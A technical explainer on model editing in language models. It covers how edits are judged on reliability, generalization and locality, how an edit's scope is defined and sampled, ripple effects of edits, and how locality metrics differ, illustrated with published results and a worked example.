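# Scope control in model editing: keeping an edit to its intended inputs

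## How language models are edited, and how an edit is judged

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes what a trained language model outputs on one matter without retraining the whole model. A developer might use it to replace an outdated officeholder, correct a false biography or stop one kind of offensive reply. The edit should also apply to rewordings and consequences of the new statement, but leave everything else unchanged. Scope control is the problem of keeping the edit within those limits. Some editing methods alter the model's internal numbers, called weights, while others attach a separate memory of corrections. Researchers judge both kinds on reliability, generalization and locality.

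### Why edit a model instead of retraining it

A language model learns from text that ends at some cutoff date, but facts keep changing afterwards. On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister, according to ABC7 New York's *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026). A model whose training text stops in early 2026 will still name Starmer. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, used the same office to illustrate editing when Boris Johnson held it. They call the statement of the desired change the edit descriptor. Here it would be the question "Who is the UK prime minister?" with the answer "Andy Burnham".

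Retraining the model on newer text would fix the error, but would be far too expensive for such a small correction. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training LLaMA, a language model from Meta, took 21 days on 2,048 specialized processors, cost more than $2.4 million, and emitted over 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a few new examples, costs much less. But when it is repeated as errors turn up, the model tends to overfit the latest correction and lose earlier ones.

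An operator can also put a note about the new prime minister into the prompt. Mitchell and colleagues cautioned that a model's predictions do not always change to match such a note. Even when they do, the operator still needs a way to determine which prompts receive the note, which is again a problem of scope.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Llama 3 8B, an open model used in many editing experiments, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A transformer uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

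Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). Attention moves information between positions: at the end of "The prime minister of the UK is", it can bring in what earlier layers computed at "UK". The MLP handles each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state they receive, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*:

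$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP.

Most weight-changing editors work on the MLP, because of a particular view of what it does. Leaving out some details, an MLP multiplies its input $x$ by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

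$$k = \sigma(W_1 x), \qquad m = W_2 k$$

The vector $k$ is typically four times as long as the hidden state. The output $m$ is a sum of the columns of $W_2$, weighted by the entries of $k$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading this as a lookup. Each unit of the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching column of the second holds what the model should add when that pattern occurs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the block this way. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole vector $k$ as a key and the whole output $m$ as its value, so that $W_2$ stores a mapping from keys to values.

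Suppose, for example, that keys have only two entries, and the model computes the key (1, 0) for the United Kingdom and (0, 1) for France. The left column of $W_2$ is then the British value, and the right column is the French value. An editor can overwrite the British value without changing the output for France. If the French key were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the same edit would add 0.6 times the change in the British value to the output for France.

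The store analogy does not establish that each fact is held in a single place. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned different parts of three models separately and inserted new answers almost perfectly at nearly every location, in attention blocks as well as MLPs. The store's keys are unrelated to the keys in attention. The memory-based editors described next also use "key" differently, for a saved vector that represents an edit's input.

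### Two families of editor

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, divide the methods by whether they change the model's own parameters.

A weight edit changes the model's own weights. The simplest method is to fine-tune a single layer until the model outputs "Andy Burnham" for the edit prompt. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, instead computes a key for the subject and a value that produces the new answer, then changes the second MLP matrix so that the key retrieves the value while other stored pairs change as little as possible. MEND uses a separate network, trained beforehand on example edits, to convert the fine-tuning signal into a weight change. All three methods produce an ordinary model of the original size. The same altered weights process every input, and no component checks whether a question concerns the prime minister.

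The other family freezes the original weights and adds a memory with a gate, a component that determines for each input whether a stored edit applies. SERAC, from Mitchell and colleagues, stores edit descriptors as text, and a small classifier estimates whether a new question falls within the scope of any stored edit. If it does, a second small model produces the answer from the question and that edit; otherwise the question goes to the unchanged base model. GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, places its gate inside the network. It keeps a codebook of hidden states from past edit prompts, each paired with a replacement vector. When a new input's hidden state is close enough to a stored one, GRACE uses the paired vector at that layer instead. A gate can fail by applying the Burnham edit to a question about France, or by not recognizing a reworded question about Britain, which then gets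 the old answer.

Newer surveys use finer categories. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists four types of method. Two of them, locating and editing and trained editors such as MEND, change existing weights, while the other two add parameters or an external memory. Some designs combine features of both families. WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies the second matrix of one MLP, trains the edits into the copy, and routes each input through either the copy or the original. It belongs with the gated methods, even though its memory consists of weights, because it keeps the original matrix and uses a gate to select between the two.

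The choice of family also affects speed. Ren and colleagues found that weight edits add no delay when the model answers, whereas memories generally do, because of the search and sometimes a longer prompt. The time needed to make an edit also varies by method. Yao and colleagues timed ten edits on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and measured half a second for MEND, about 5 seconds for SERAC and 147 seconds for ROME. Those times exclude training, which took more than 7 hours for MEND and more than 36 for SERAC.

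### Reliability, generalization and locality

The three measures correspond to three kinds of test input. For the change of prime minister they could look like this:

| Measure | Example input | Desired result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "Who is the UK prime minister?" (the edit prompt itself) | Andy Burnham |
| Generalization | "Which politician now heads the British government?" | Andy Burnham |
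| Locality | "Who is the president of France?" | The same answer as before the edit |

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edit prompt; some papers call it efficacy or edit success. Generalization is how often the model also gives the new answer on other inputs that the edit should change. Locality, or specificity, is the degree to which the model's behavior stays the same on inputs outside the edit's scope. It is usually defined by comparison with the unedited model, whether or not that model was right. If the model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia before an edit to an unrelated fact, a perfectly local edit leaves that mistake in place.

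Yao and colleagues set out these definitions in 2023, and they remain standard. *ROSE* (2026), on editing models that process images as well as text, uses the same three. In most benchmarks generalization covers only paraphrases. Ren and colleagues use a separate measure, called portability, for the harder test of whether the edited model can also infer that Starmer is no longer prime minister.

### Two extreme editors

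Suppose a hypothetical exact-match editor stores the string "Who is the UK prime minister?" and returns "Andy Burnham" only when an input matches it character for character. Its reliability and locality are both 100%, since the stored question gets the new answer and nothing else changes. Its generalization is zero, because the model still answers "Starmer" if the question mark is missing. A hypothetical one-answer editor makes the model output "Andy Burnham" for every input. Its reliability and generalization are both 100%, but its locality is essentially zero, because the model also gives that answer when asked who the president of France is.

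Neither editor is useful, yet each has a perfect score on two of the three measures, and both have the same reliability score. Both also have a mean of about 67%, which would rank them above a far more useful editor that scored 65% on every measure. A harmonic mean is a better summary because it falls to zero when any component is zero. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) uses one for this kind of overall score.

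Real methods come surprisingly close to both extremes. Wang and colleagues made single edits to LLaMA-2-7B, using ZsRE, a common question-answering dataset, and reported these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| FT-EWC | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

FT-EWC is fine-tuning with a penalty intended to protect what the model learned earlier. After 1,000 edits, GRACE still had a reliability of 0.93 and perfect locality, but its generalization had dropped to 0.08. Ren and colleagues observed the same pattern on a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. After a single GRACE edit, the model answered 3% of paraphrased prompts correctly, the same share as with no edit.

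Yao and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements, and measured 99.90% reliability, 97.53% generalization and 1.02% locality. The low locality means that the edit changed the results of almost all the unrelated tests. The model may not have given the new answer in every case, since a damaged model can also go wrong in other ways.

Recent methods can still fail to confine an edit to its intended inputs. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with LocFT-BF, the improved fine-tuning method of Yang and colleagues. On CounterFact, it reached 99.77% reliability, 55.83% generalization and 1.87% locality. OVERTONE, a related method, ranked second overall in the comparison despite a locality of 1.83%. The ranking used an unweighted average of the three measures and a score for general ability.

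### What the published figures cover

Apart from any problem with scope, many reported success rates are too high because of a common test procedure called teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens while scoring each later one. A model that would have started with "Keir" is given "Andy" and only has to continue with "Burnham". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method was less reliable when the model generated its own answer, with the largest drops among the weaker methods. Ren and colleagues, who also let models generate freely, found that every weight-changing method fell well short of the near-perfect scores that earlier work had reported for single edits.

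The models in these experiments are also small. Yao and colleagues stopped at 20 billion parameters for lack of computing power. Ren and colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 and 8 billion, with further checks at 13 and 14 billion. Yang and colleagues edited a model with 72 billion and described the test as an order of magnitude beyond mainstream practice. Nearly all of this work uses open models, because weight edits and gates that compare hidden states both require access to the weights. Developers of the strongest current systems generally keep their weights private, so the published scores don't measure those systems.

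Results on one open model do not automatically carry over to another. In tests by Yao and colleagues, ROME's reliability on ZsRE was 99.34% on GPT-NeoX-20B but 22.23% on OPT-13B. They traced the failure to a matrix that ROME has to invert, which has no inverse in OPT-13B.

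## Edit scope: which inputs an edit should change

To score generalization or locality, a tester first has to decide which inputs an edit should change. Mitchell and colleagues call the set of those inputs the edit scope. They define the scope $S(z)$ of an edit descriptor $z$ as the set of inputs whose true label, or correct answer, the edit affects. Write $y(x)$ for the correct answer to input $x$ before the edit, and $y_z(x)$ for the correct answer if the edited statement holds. Then

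$$S(z) = \{x : y_z(x) \neq y(x)\}$$

All other inputs are out of scope. Scope is defined by comparing correct answers, so the model's earlier answers don't affect it. The Burnham edit has the same scope whether the model previously answered Starmer or Boris Johnson. Many benchmarks insert deliberately false statements, and for those $y_z(x)$ is the answer that would be correct if the statement were true.

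An in-scope input is hard if getting from the edit to the right answer takes some reasoning, as with "True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister." A hard out-of-scope input, or hard negative, resembles an in-scope one but keeps its old answer, as with "Who is the prime minister of Canada?"

### Sampling a scope that nobody can list

Nobody can list every input in $S(z)$, because there are unlimited ways to ask who runs Britain, and for some inputs it is unclear whether the answer changes. Mitchell and colleagues therefore use two sampling functions. $I(z)$ returns an in-scope input with its new correct answer, and $O(z)$ returns an out-of-scope input. $O(z)$ doesn't need to return an answer, because the edited model only has to match the unedited one.

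In practice, each function is a procedure for generating test questions. $I$ may reword the edit question by translating it into another language and back, or use pairs that people matched by hand. $O$ may select questions whose vectors, computed by a sentence-embedding model, are close to that of the edit question.

The way a test's in-scope inputs are chosen has a large effect on the scores. Mitchell and colleagues tested editors on a question-answering set whose in-scope inputs were rewordings, then on a harder version that drew its edits from the same data but added true/false questions and entailed facts. With ten edits at once, MEND's success on in-scope inputs fell from 82% to 48%, and fine-tuning's fell from 57% to 32%.

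In one fact-checking dataset, small differences can determine whether a claim falls within an edit's scope. One edit states that Idaho had 50 confirmed coronavirus cases as of March 23, and the claim that Idaho had fewer than 70 before March 24, 2020 is in scope. Another edit concerns American football teams that reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, but a nearly identical claim about 1995 to 2017 is out of scope.

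Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, inspected 128 samples from CounterFact by hand and found wrong labels on 12.5% of the in-scope examples and 36.9% of the out-of-scope ones. An editor that behaves correctly can therefore lose points on the unfiltered data.

### Sorting the candidates

The definition gives these verdicts for the change from Starmer to Burnham:

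| Kind of input | Example | Correct answer, before → after | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which politician now heads the British government?" | Starmer → Burnham | Yes |
| True/false form | "True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister." | True → False | Yes |
| Reversed question | "Which country has Andy Burnham as prime minister?" | None → the UK | Yes |
| Entailed fact | "Who chairs the British cabinet?" | Starmer → Burnham | Yes |
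| Multi-step consequence | "Where did the UK prime minister take a first degree?" | Leeds → Cambridge | Yes |
| Other fact about the same subject | "What is the capital of the UK?" | London → London | No |
| Other subject, same relation | "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" | No change | No |

In the multi-step case, the facts form a chain. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) represents each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, where the object of one fact is the subject of the next. Here the chain runs from the UK to Starmer to Leeds. Once the edit replaces Starmer with Burnham, the next link starts from a different person, so every later link may change too.

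The form of a question does not determine whether it is in scope, however. "Which party does the UK prime minister belong to?" is also a multi-step question, but it is out of scope because the answer is Labour both before and after the edit. "True or false: Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister" is out of scope too, because it was already false and remains so. A question about the same person, such as "What is Andy Burnham's job?", can be in scope. "Who was UK prime minister in January 2026?" is almost identical to the edit prompt, but its answer is still Starmer. A benchmark that sorts its questions by form alone will mislabel some of these. It will also credit a model that ignored the edit for answering the Labour question correctly.

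Even a simple change in the form of a question can make an editor fail. Chen and colleagues turned 512 CounterFact edits into questions beginning "Is it true that", and SERAC got every one wrong. Asked whether it was true that Boris Johnson was prime minister, it answered "Boris Johnson". A fully fine-tuned model got 4.7% right, less than the unedited model's 9.4%. Their own method, EREN, which has a language model read the stored edits as notes before answering, scored 100%.

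### Why one example does not fix its scope

An editor usually receives only a prompt and its new answer. There is a general argument that this cannot determine the scope:

1. Many different edited models give the new answer to the edit prompt.
2. Those models give different answers to other inputs.
3. The example therefore cannot select one of them, and the selection depends on biases in the editing method and the original model.

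The exact-match and one-answer editors described earlier are enough to establish the first two steps. Both return "Andy Burnham" for the edit prompt, but their outputs differ for almost every other input.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, put the argument in terms of probability. An editor fits the model's distribution $P_{\theta'}$ to a target distribution $p$ that covers only the text of the edit. The fit is perfect when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, reaches zero:

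$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, P_{\theta'}] = 0$$

A question $q$ that does not occur in the edit text has $p(q) = 0$ and adds nothing to the divergence, so the model can fit the text perfectly whatever it answers to $q$.

Their experiments show the biases at work. They made single false edits, such as moving the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. Then they checked how often the edited model gave "Philadelphia" a higher probability than the correct answer on prompts outside the scope. One kind of prompt kept the subject ("The profession of Spike Hughes is"), and another kept the relation ("Max Mosley originates from"). These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B; in the edit-prompt column, the comparison is with the old answer:

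| Editor | New answer preferred on the edit prompt | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 26.0% | 60.1% |
| ROME | 100% | 57.4% | 15.5% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 72.9% | 18.3% |

All four editors fit the edit almost perfectly. But MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, mostly disturbed other facts about the same subject, while MEND mostly disturbed the same fact about other subjects. MEMIT's pattern also held on Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5-9B, with disturbance rates of 70–75% for the same subject and 19–21% for other subjects.

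Ye and colleagues trace this to MEMIT's design, which makes the layers output a new vector in response to the subject's hidden state. The edit should change the answer only when both the subject and the relation match, but a cruder rule that produces "Philadelphia" whenever Spike Hughes comes up fits the edit just as well.

A seemingly minor setting, such as the learning rate, can matter more than a constraint designed to prevent overfitting. Methods descended from ROME usually compute the new vector with a high learning rate of 0.5, then shrink the vector if it grows too long. Ye and colleagues found that this leaves the vector far outside the model's normal range. They lowered the rate to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25. With these settings, MEMIT did better on Llama on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three constraints to prevent overfitting. The old setting had remained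 in use because it fits the edit prompt equally well.

One reply is that an editor need not work from a single example, because the scope can be specified in training data. Ye and colleagues list ways to do this. A developer can add consequences of the edit to the training text, but this takes time and never covers every question. A developer can also train an editor on many sample edits, which is the purpose of $I$ and $O$, but any gaps in the samples carry over to the editor. For example, when Chen and colleagues trained SERAC with randomly chosen out-of-scope questions, it preserved 89% of answers about neighboring subjects but only 33% of answers about unrelated facts on the same subject. Adding similar questions as negative examples raised the 33% to 63%.

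An instruction could also state the scope in words, for example "apply this to the office and its consequences, but not to past holders". A model still has to interpret that sentence for each input, but it has far more information about the scope than a lone example gives. So the argument holds for a lone example but does not rule out specifying a scope by other means.

### Edits with uncertain consequences

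Sometimes even a careful person could not say what the correct answers are after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, connect this to belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Suppose an edit states that the UK prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. The question "Where does the prime minister live?" is clearly in scope, but the edit does not determine the new address. An edit can also make other claims more or less likely. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.

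Which inputs an edit should change can also depend on which old beliefs stay fixed. For example, if an edit places the Eiffel Tower near Tokyo, keeping Tokyo in Japan implies that the tower is now in Japan, while keeping the tower in France implies that Tokyo is now in France. In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) call the fixed beliefs the deduction anchor, and everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together the editing boundary. If the anchor is empty, almost nothing follows from the edit except its own paraphrases. Keeping every belief that does not directly contradict the edit also fails, because it keeps both Tokyo in Japan and the tower in France, which together contradict the edit. Liu and colleagues attribute the paraphrase-only view to Mitchell and colleagues, whose original definition explicitly includes entailed facts.

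Their remedy is to replace the bare fact with a description of an event that caused it. They had GPT-3.5 write such descriptions for CounterFact edits, along with test questions, including at least one that the event didn't settle and for which the correct answer was "I don't know". Models answered with more certainty when given the event than when given the fact alone. Real updates often come with this context. For example, a report that Burnham succeeded Starmer on 20 July 2026 makes it clear that Starmer left office and that facts about earlier dates are unaffected.

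Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the right answer is always computable. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about people and places in which some properties make others likely. Someone's place of education, for example, affects their probable occupation. A separate Bayesian model calculated what a rational agent should believe after each edit:

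$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\, p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

Here $s$ is the person, $r_u$ is the relation "educated at", $o_u$ is a possible school, $r_d$ is the relation "occupation", and $o_d$ is a possible job. Editing the school changes the last factor, which changes the probability of each job.

The researchers then made the edits with a light form of fine-tuning. The model gave the new answer to the edit prompt every time. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model answered that question correctly only 1% of the time. Accuracy on questions about other people barely changed. The test used one editing method and a very small model, and a larger model might well do better. Still, the test shows that an edit can be reliable and leave other subjects alone while missing nearly all of its probable consequences.

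### Tests of ripple effects

Consequences that are certain to follow from an edit are easier to test than those that are only probable. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. They call the size of this set the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because the model must also change the country of the Colosseum and many other facts, while giving the singer Prince a new sibling affects far fewer.

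The RippleEdits benchmark has six kinds of test, four of which check whether related answers change with the edit. After an edit that adds a sibling for Prince, the model should also list Prince as the new sibling's sibling. It should be able to give the professions of Prince's siblings, including the new one, and name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should give the same answers when Prince is called by his alias, Prince Roger Nelson. The other two kinds check that the model still lists Prince's existing siblings and that unrelated facts, such as who his mother is, stay the same.

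Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and test questions that the model could answer beforehand. ROME, MEND and MEMIT still averaged between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 87% in every setting. Accuracy on logical consequences was much lower, especially for well-known subjects. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on them for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

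ROME's edits often missed changes they should have made and damaged facts they should have left alone. On GPT-2, ROME averaged 26.5% on logical consequences of the edit and 37.6% on unrelated facts about the same subject. Among 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in only about a fifth. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, this simple method beat ROME by 29 points on average. *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of multi-step questions, reported a similar result for real changes of fact on GPT-J. Every method except fine-tuning inserted the facts almost perfectly, but the edited models did much worse on questions that depended on those facts. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning recovered a good part of the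 loss.

Newer models often recall an edited fact and reason from it without being prompted to. In an ordinary chat format, Ye and colleagues asked edited models multi-step questions, such as which famous food is associated with the city that Spike Hughes comes from. Another language model graded the answers on their use of the new fact, and its grades agreed closely with human ones. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 after ROME edits, compared with 6.4 without them. Of the answers, 57% got full marks and 24% got zero. In 81% of the correct answers, the model recalled the edited fact first and then took the next step.

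The low scores of 2023 therefore partly reflect older models that had to answer without reasoning first. An edit does not have to install every consequence if the model can work them out. But Ye and colleagues used the chat format only for multi-step questions, so it is unclear whether reasoning also stops an edit from changing other facts about its subject. Reasoning can also lead a model to invent details. After an edit moved a German railway station to Switzerland, the model correctly listed the Swiss official languages but invented a location for the station, the canton of Aargau.

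No current benchmark covers the whole scope of an edit. RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edited fact, and it uses 54 relations and hand-written rules. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) calls writing such rules laborious and difficult to scale. RippleEdits also doesn't check distant facts, such as whether an edit to the capital of France changes the population of Poland.

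### Several edits at once

Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of a set of edits as the union of the individual scopes, $S(Z) = \bigcup_i S(z_i)$. Chen and colleagues point out that this is wrong, because edits can together imply something that none of them implies alone.

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) includes an example from MQuAKE with two edits. One changes the citizenship of the music manager Lou Pearlman from the United States to India, and the other changes the capital of India from New Delhi to Taloga. After either edit alone, the answer to "Is Taloga the capital of Pearlman's country?" is still no, because the capital would be New Delhi with only the citizenship edit and Washington with only the capital edit. The question is therefore outside the scope of each edit, but the two edits together change its answer to yes.

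The union of the edits' scopes can also be too large. Suppose one edit records that Starmer has been replaced as prime minister, and a second records that he has returned to office. The question of who is prime minister is in the scope of both edits, but its correct answer after both is the same as before either.

An editor that retrieves only the single best-matching edit cannot handle the Taloga question. Chen and colleagues tested EREN on questions that required combining several stored passages. Accuracy rose sharply once the model could read more than one passage, reaching 71% at best, compared with 23% for the unedited model.

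### Rules and behavior

Editing a rule differs in scope from editing a fact because a rule applies to unlimited cases. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, edited 200 rules from mathematics and physics. One edit changes the geometric mean of two numbers from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. The model should then give the new formula, describe it in words, and apply it, so that its answer for 16 and 9 changes from 12 to 5. The scope includes almost every pair of numbers, but not 2 and 2, for which both formulas give 2.

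A rule can be expressed as a formula, a description or numerical cases, and editors designed for single facts tend to update one form without the others. One method edits formulas and descriptions together in early layers and numerical cases separately in middle layers. Across four models, it improved consistency between the forms by an average of 50 percentage points over the strongest existing method, and correct application to numerical cases by 14 points.

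For edits to behavior, there may be no true label. Mitchell and colleagues used descriptors such as "Topic: jazz Sentiment: positive" to change a chatbot's attitude to a subject. Many replies would satisfy this edit, so they measured whether the model favored replies with the right sentiment and stayed on topic. The developer's intention determines which inputs the edit should change, and that intention can be vague. A negative edit about bananas should presumably change the reply to "What do you think of bananas?", but the descriptor does not specify whether the edit covers banana bread. In their tests, the inputs sampled from $I$ were requests for an opinion on the edited topic, and those from $O$ were prompts about other topics. Neither set included neutral questions about the edited topic, such as how to store bananas, so the tests could not detect whether the model had started to insert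 negative opinions into its answers to them.

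## Locality: how disturbance outside the scope is measured

A locality score depends on how the tester compares the edited model with the original and which out-of-scope inputs they use. Published papers differ on both, so two scores called locality, or specificity, may measure different things.

### Comparing the edited model with the original

Write $f(x)$ for the original model's answer to input $x$, $f_*(x)$ for the edited model's answer, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the out-of-scope test inputs. The simplest measure is the share of answers that stay the same:

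$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_*(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Mitchell and colleagues instead report the share of answers that change, which they call drawdown:

$$\text{DD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_*(x_i) \neq f(x_i)] = 1 - \text{Locality}$$

Neither measure detects a change that leaves the top answer the same, and both count a harmless switch from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT" as damage. Some papers match tokens instead of whole answers. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) compares the last tokens of the two outputs one by one, taking as many tokens as the reference answer has. If each word is one token, a change from "University of Oxford" to "University of London" lowers the score by only a third of a point, although the answer is now a different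 university.

The probabilities behind an answer contain more information than the answer itself. Let $P(w)$ and $P_*(w)$ be the probabilities that the original and edited models give to $w$ as the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_*) = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P_*(w)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and edited models' output distributions is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. Mitchell and colleagues used it to measure drawdown, the disturbance outside an edit's scope, for chatbot replies, where no single reply is the right one. But a value such as 0.4 means little by itself, and the divergence also counts changes no user would notice. If it is computed for the next token alone, it misses anything that goes wrong later in the answer.

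Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), track the probability of one answer only. Let $p$ and $p_*$ be the probabilities, before and after the edit, that the model gives the edit's new answer to a prompt about a similar subject. Their normalized neighborhood score is

$$1 - \frac{|p_* - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

The denominator is the largest change possible from $p$, so a score of 1 means no change and 0 means the greatest possible change. The score detects a new answer that spreads to other subjects, but it misses a collapse in the old answer's probability if that probability goes to a third word. Hase and colleagues also rate the edit with a rewrite score, $(p_* - p)/(1 - p)$, computed on the edit prompt. This score is the fraction of the possible gain that the edit achieved. Their paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of that prompt.

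Other measures leave out the original model and check the edited one against a reference answer $y$ that the dataset supplies. There are three common versions:

- Exact match is the share of inputs for which $f_*(x) = y$, word for word.
- Token accuracy uses teacher forcing. It is the share of positions $t$ at which the edited model ranks the reference token $y_t$ first, given the question and the earlier reference tokens.
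- Comparison accuracy is the share of inputs for which $P_*(y \mid x) > P_*(y_{\text{new}} \mid x)$, where $y_{\text{new}}$ is the edit's new answer. CounterFact papers call this the neighborhood score too, although it is a different formula from that of Hase and colleagues. The average difference between the two probabilities is the neighborhood magnitude.

These measures count correct answers instead of unchanged ones. An edit loses a point if it preserves one of the original model's mistakes and gains a point if it accidentally corrects one. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth et al., 2025) defines locality as unchanged answers but reports accuracy. On its benchmark, WikiBigEdit, the unedited Llama-2-7B scores 48.6% on the locality questions, and a version fine-tuned on the edits scores 58.4%. Under the paper's definition, the unedited model would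 score 100%, and no edited model could score higher.

The broadest check is whether the edited model can still do unrelated work, such as mathematics or reading comprehension. If $A$ and $A_*$ are its benchmark scores before and after editing, the retained performance is $A_*/A$. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a general-capabilities metric of this sort to the standard ones. *The Mirage of Model Editing* explains that this is needed because locality tests cover too narrow a range of inputs to reveal all of an edit's side effects, and several studies have found that editing can badly reduce performance on other tasks. But such a score is too coarse to test scope. A model could keep its full mathematics score and still name Andy Burnham as the prime minister of Canada. Gains on some questions can also offset losses on others.

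### A worked example

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the test prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is". The edit and the prompt come from CounterFact, but the probabilities below are invented. The original model gives 0.90 to "French", 0.01 to "English" and 0.09 to all other words together.

In case A, the edit moves much of the probability to the new answer: "French" falls to 0.45, "English" rises to 0.40, and the other words get 0.15. In case B, "French" falls to 0.20 and "English" stays at 0.01. The remaining 0.79 is spread over so many words that none of them overtakes "French". If the other words keep their relative proportions, the divergence in case A, with natural logarithms, is

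$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.45} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.40} + 0.09\ln\frac{0.09}{0.15} \approx 0.54$$

and the normalized neighborhood score is $1 - 0.39/0.99 \approx 0.61$. The full results are:

| Measure | Case A | Case B | Value for no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unchanged answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drawdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match with "French" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
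| Normalized neighborhood score | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.54 | 1.16 | 0 |

Four of the six measures detect no disturbance in either case. The normalized neighborhood score detects it only in case A, while the divergence detects it in both cases. The disturbance matters in practice because chatbots often sample their words at random according to these probabilities. Without further adjustment, the original model would answer "English" 1% of the time, and the edited model in case A would do so 40% of the time.

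The measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.46 to "French" and 0.44 to "English", and the edit swaps the two values. The answer changes, so the drawdown is 1, but the divergence is only about 0.001. A drawdown of 10% could therefore consist of a few serious changes or of many small ones that reversed near-ties.

### How the test inputs decide the score

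The three datasets behind most of these scores choose their out-of-scope inputs, or negatives, in different ways:

| Dataset | Edit | Out-of-scope test input | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | "Who is the Sun Public License named after?" → Sun Micro Devices | "What continent is Mount Whillans found on?" | Nothing |
| CounterFact | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" → English | "The native language of Montesquieu is" | The relation and the old answer |
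| WikiBigEdit | "At which university did Zonia Baber receive her education?" → Chicago State University | "At which university did Zonia Baber teach?" | The subject and a similar relation |

The question about Baber's education is an example from Thede and colleagues; the negative beside it is an invented one that follows their recipe.

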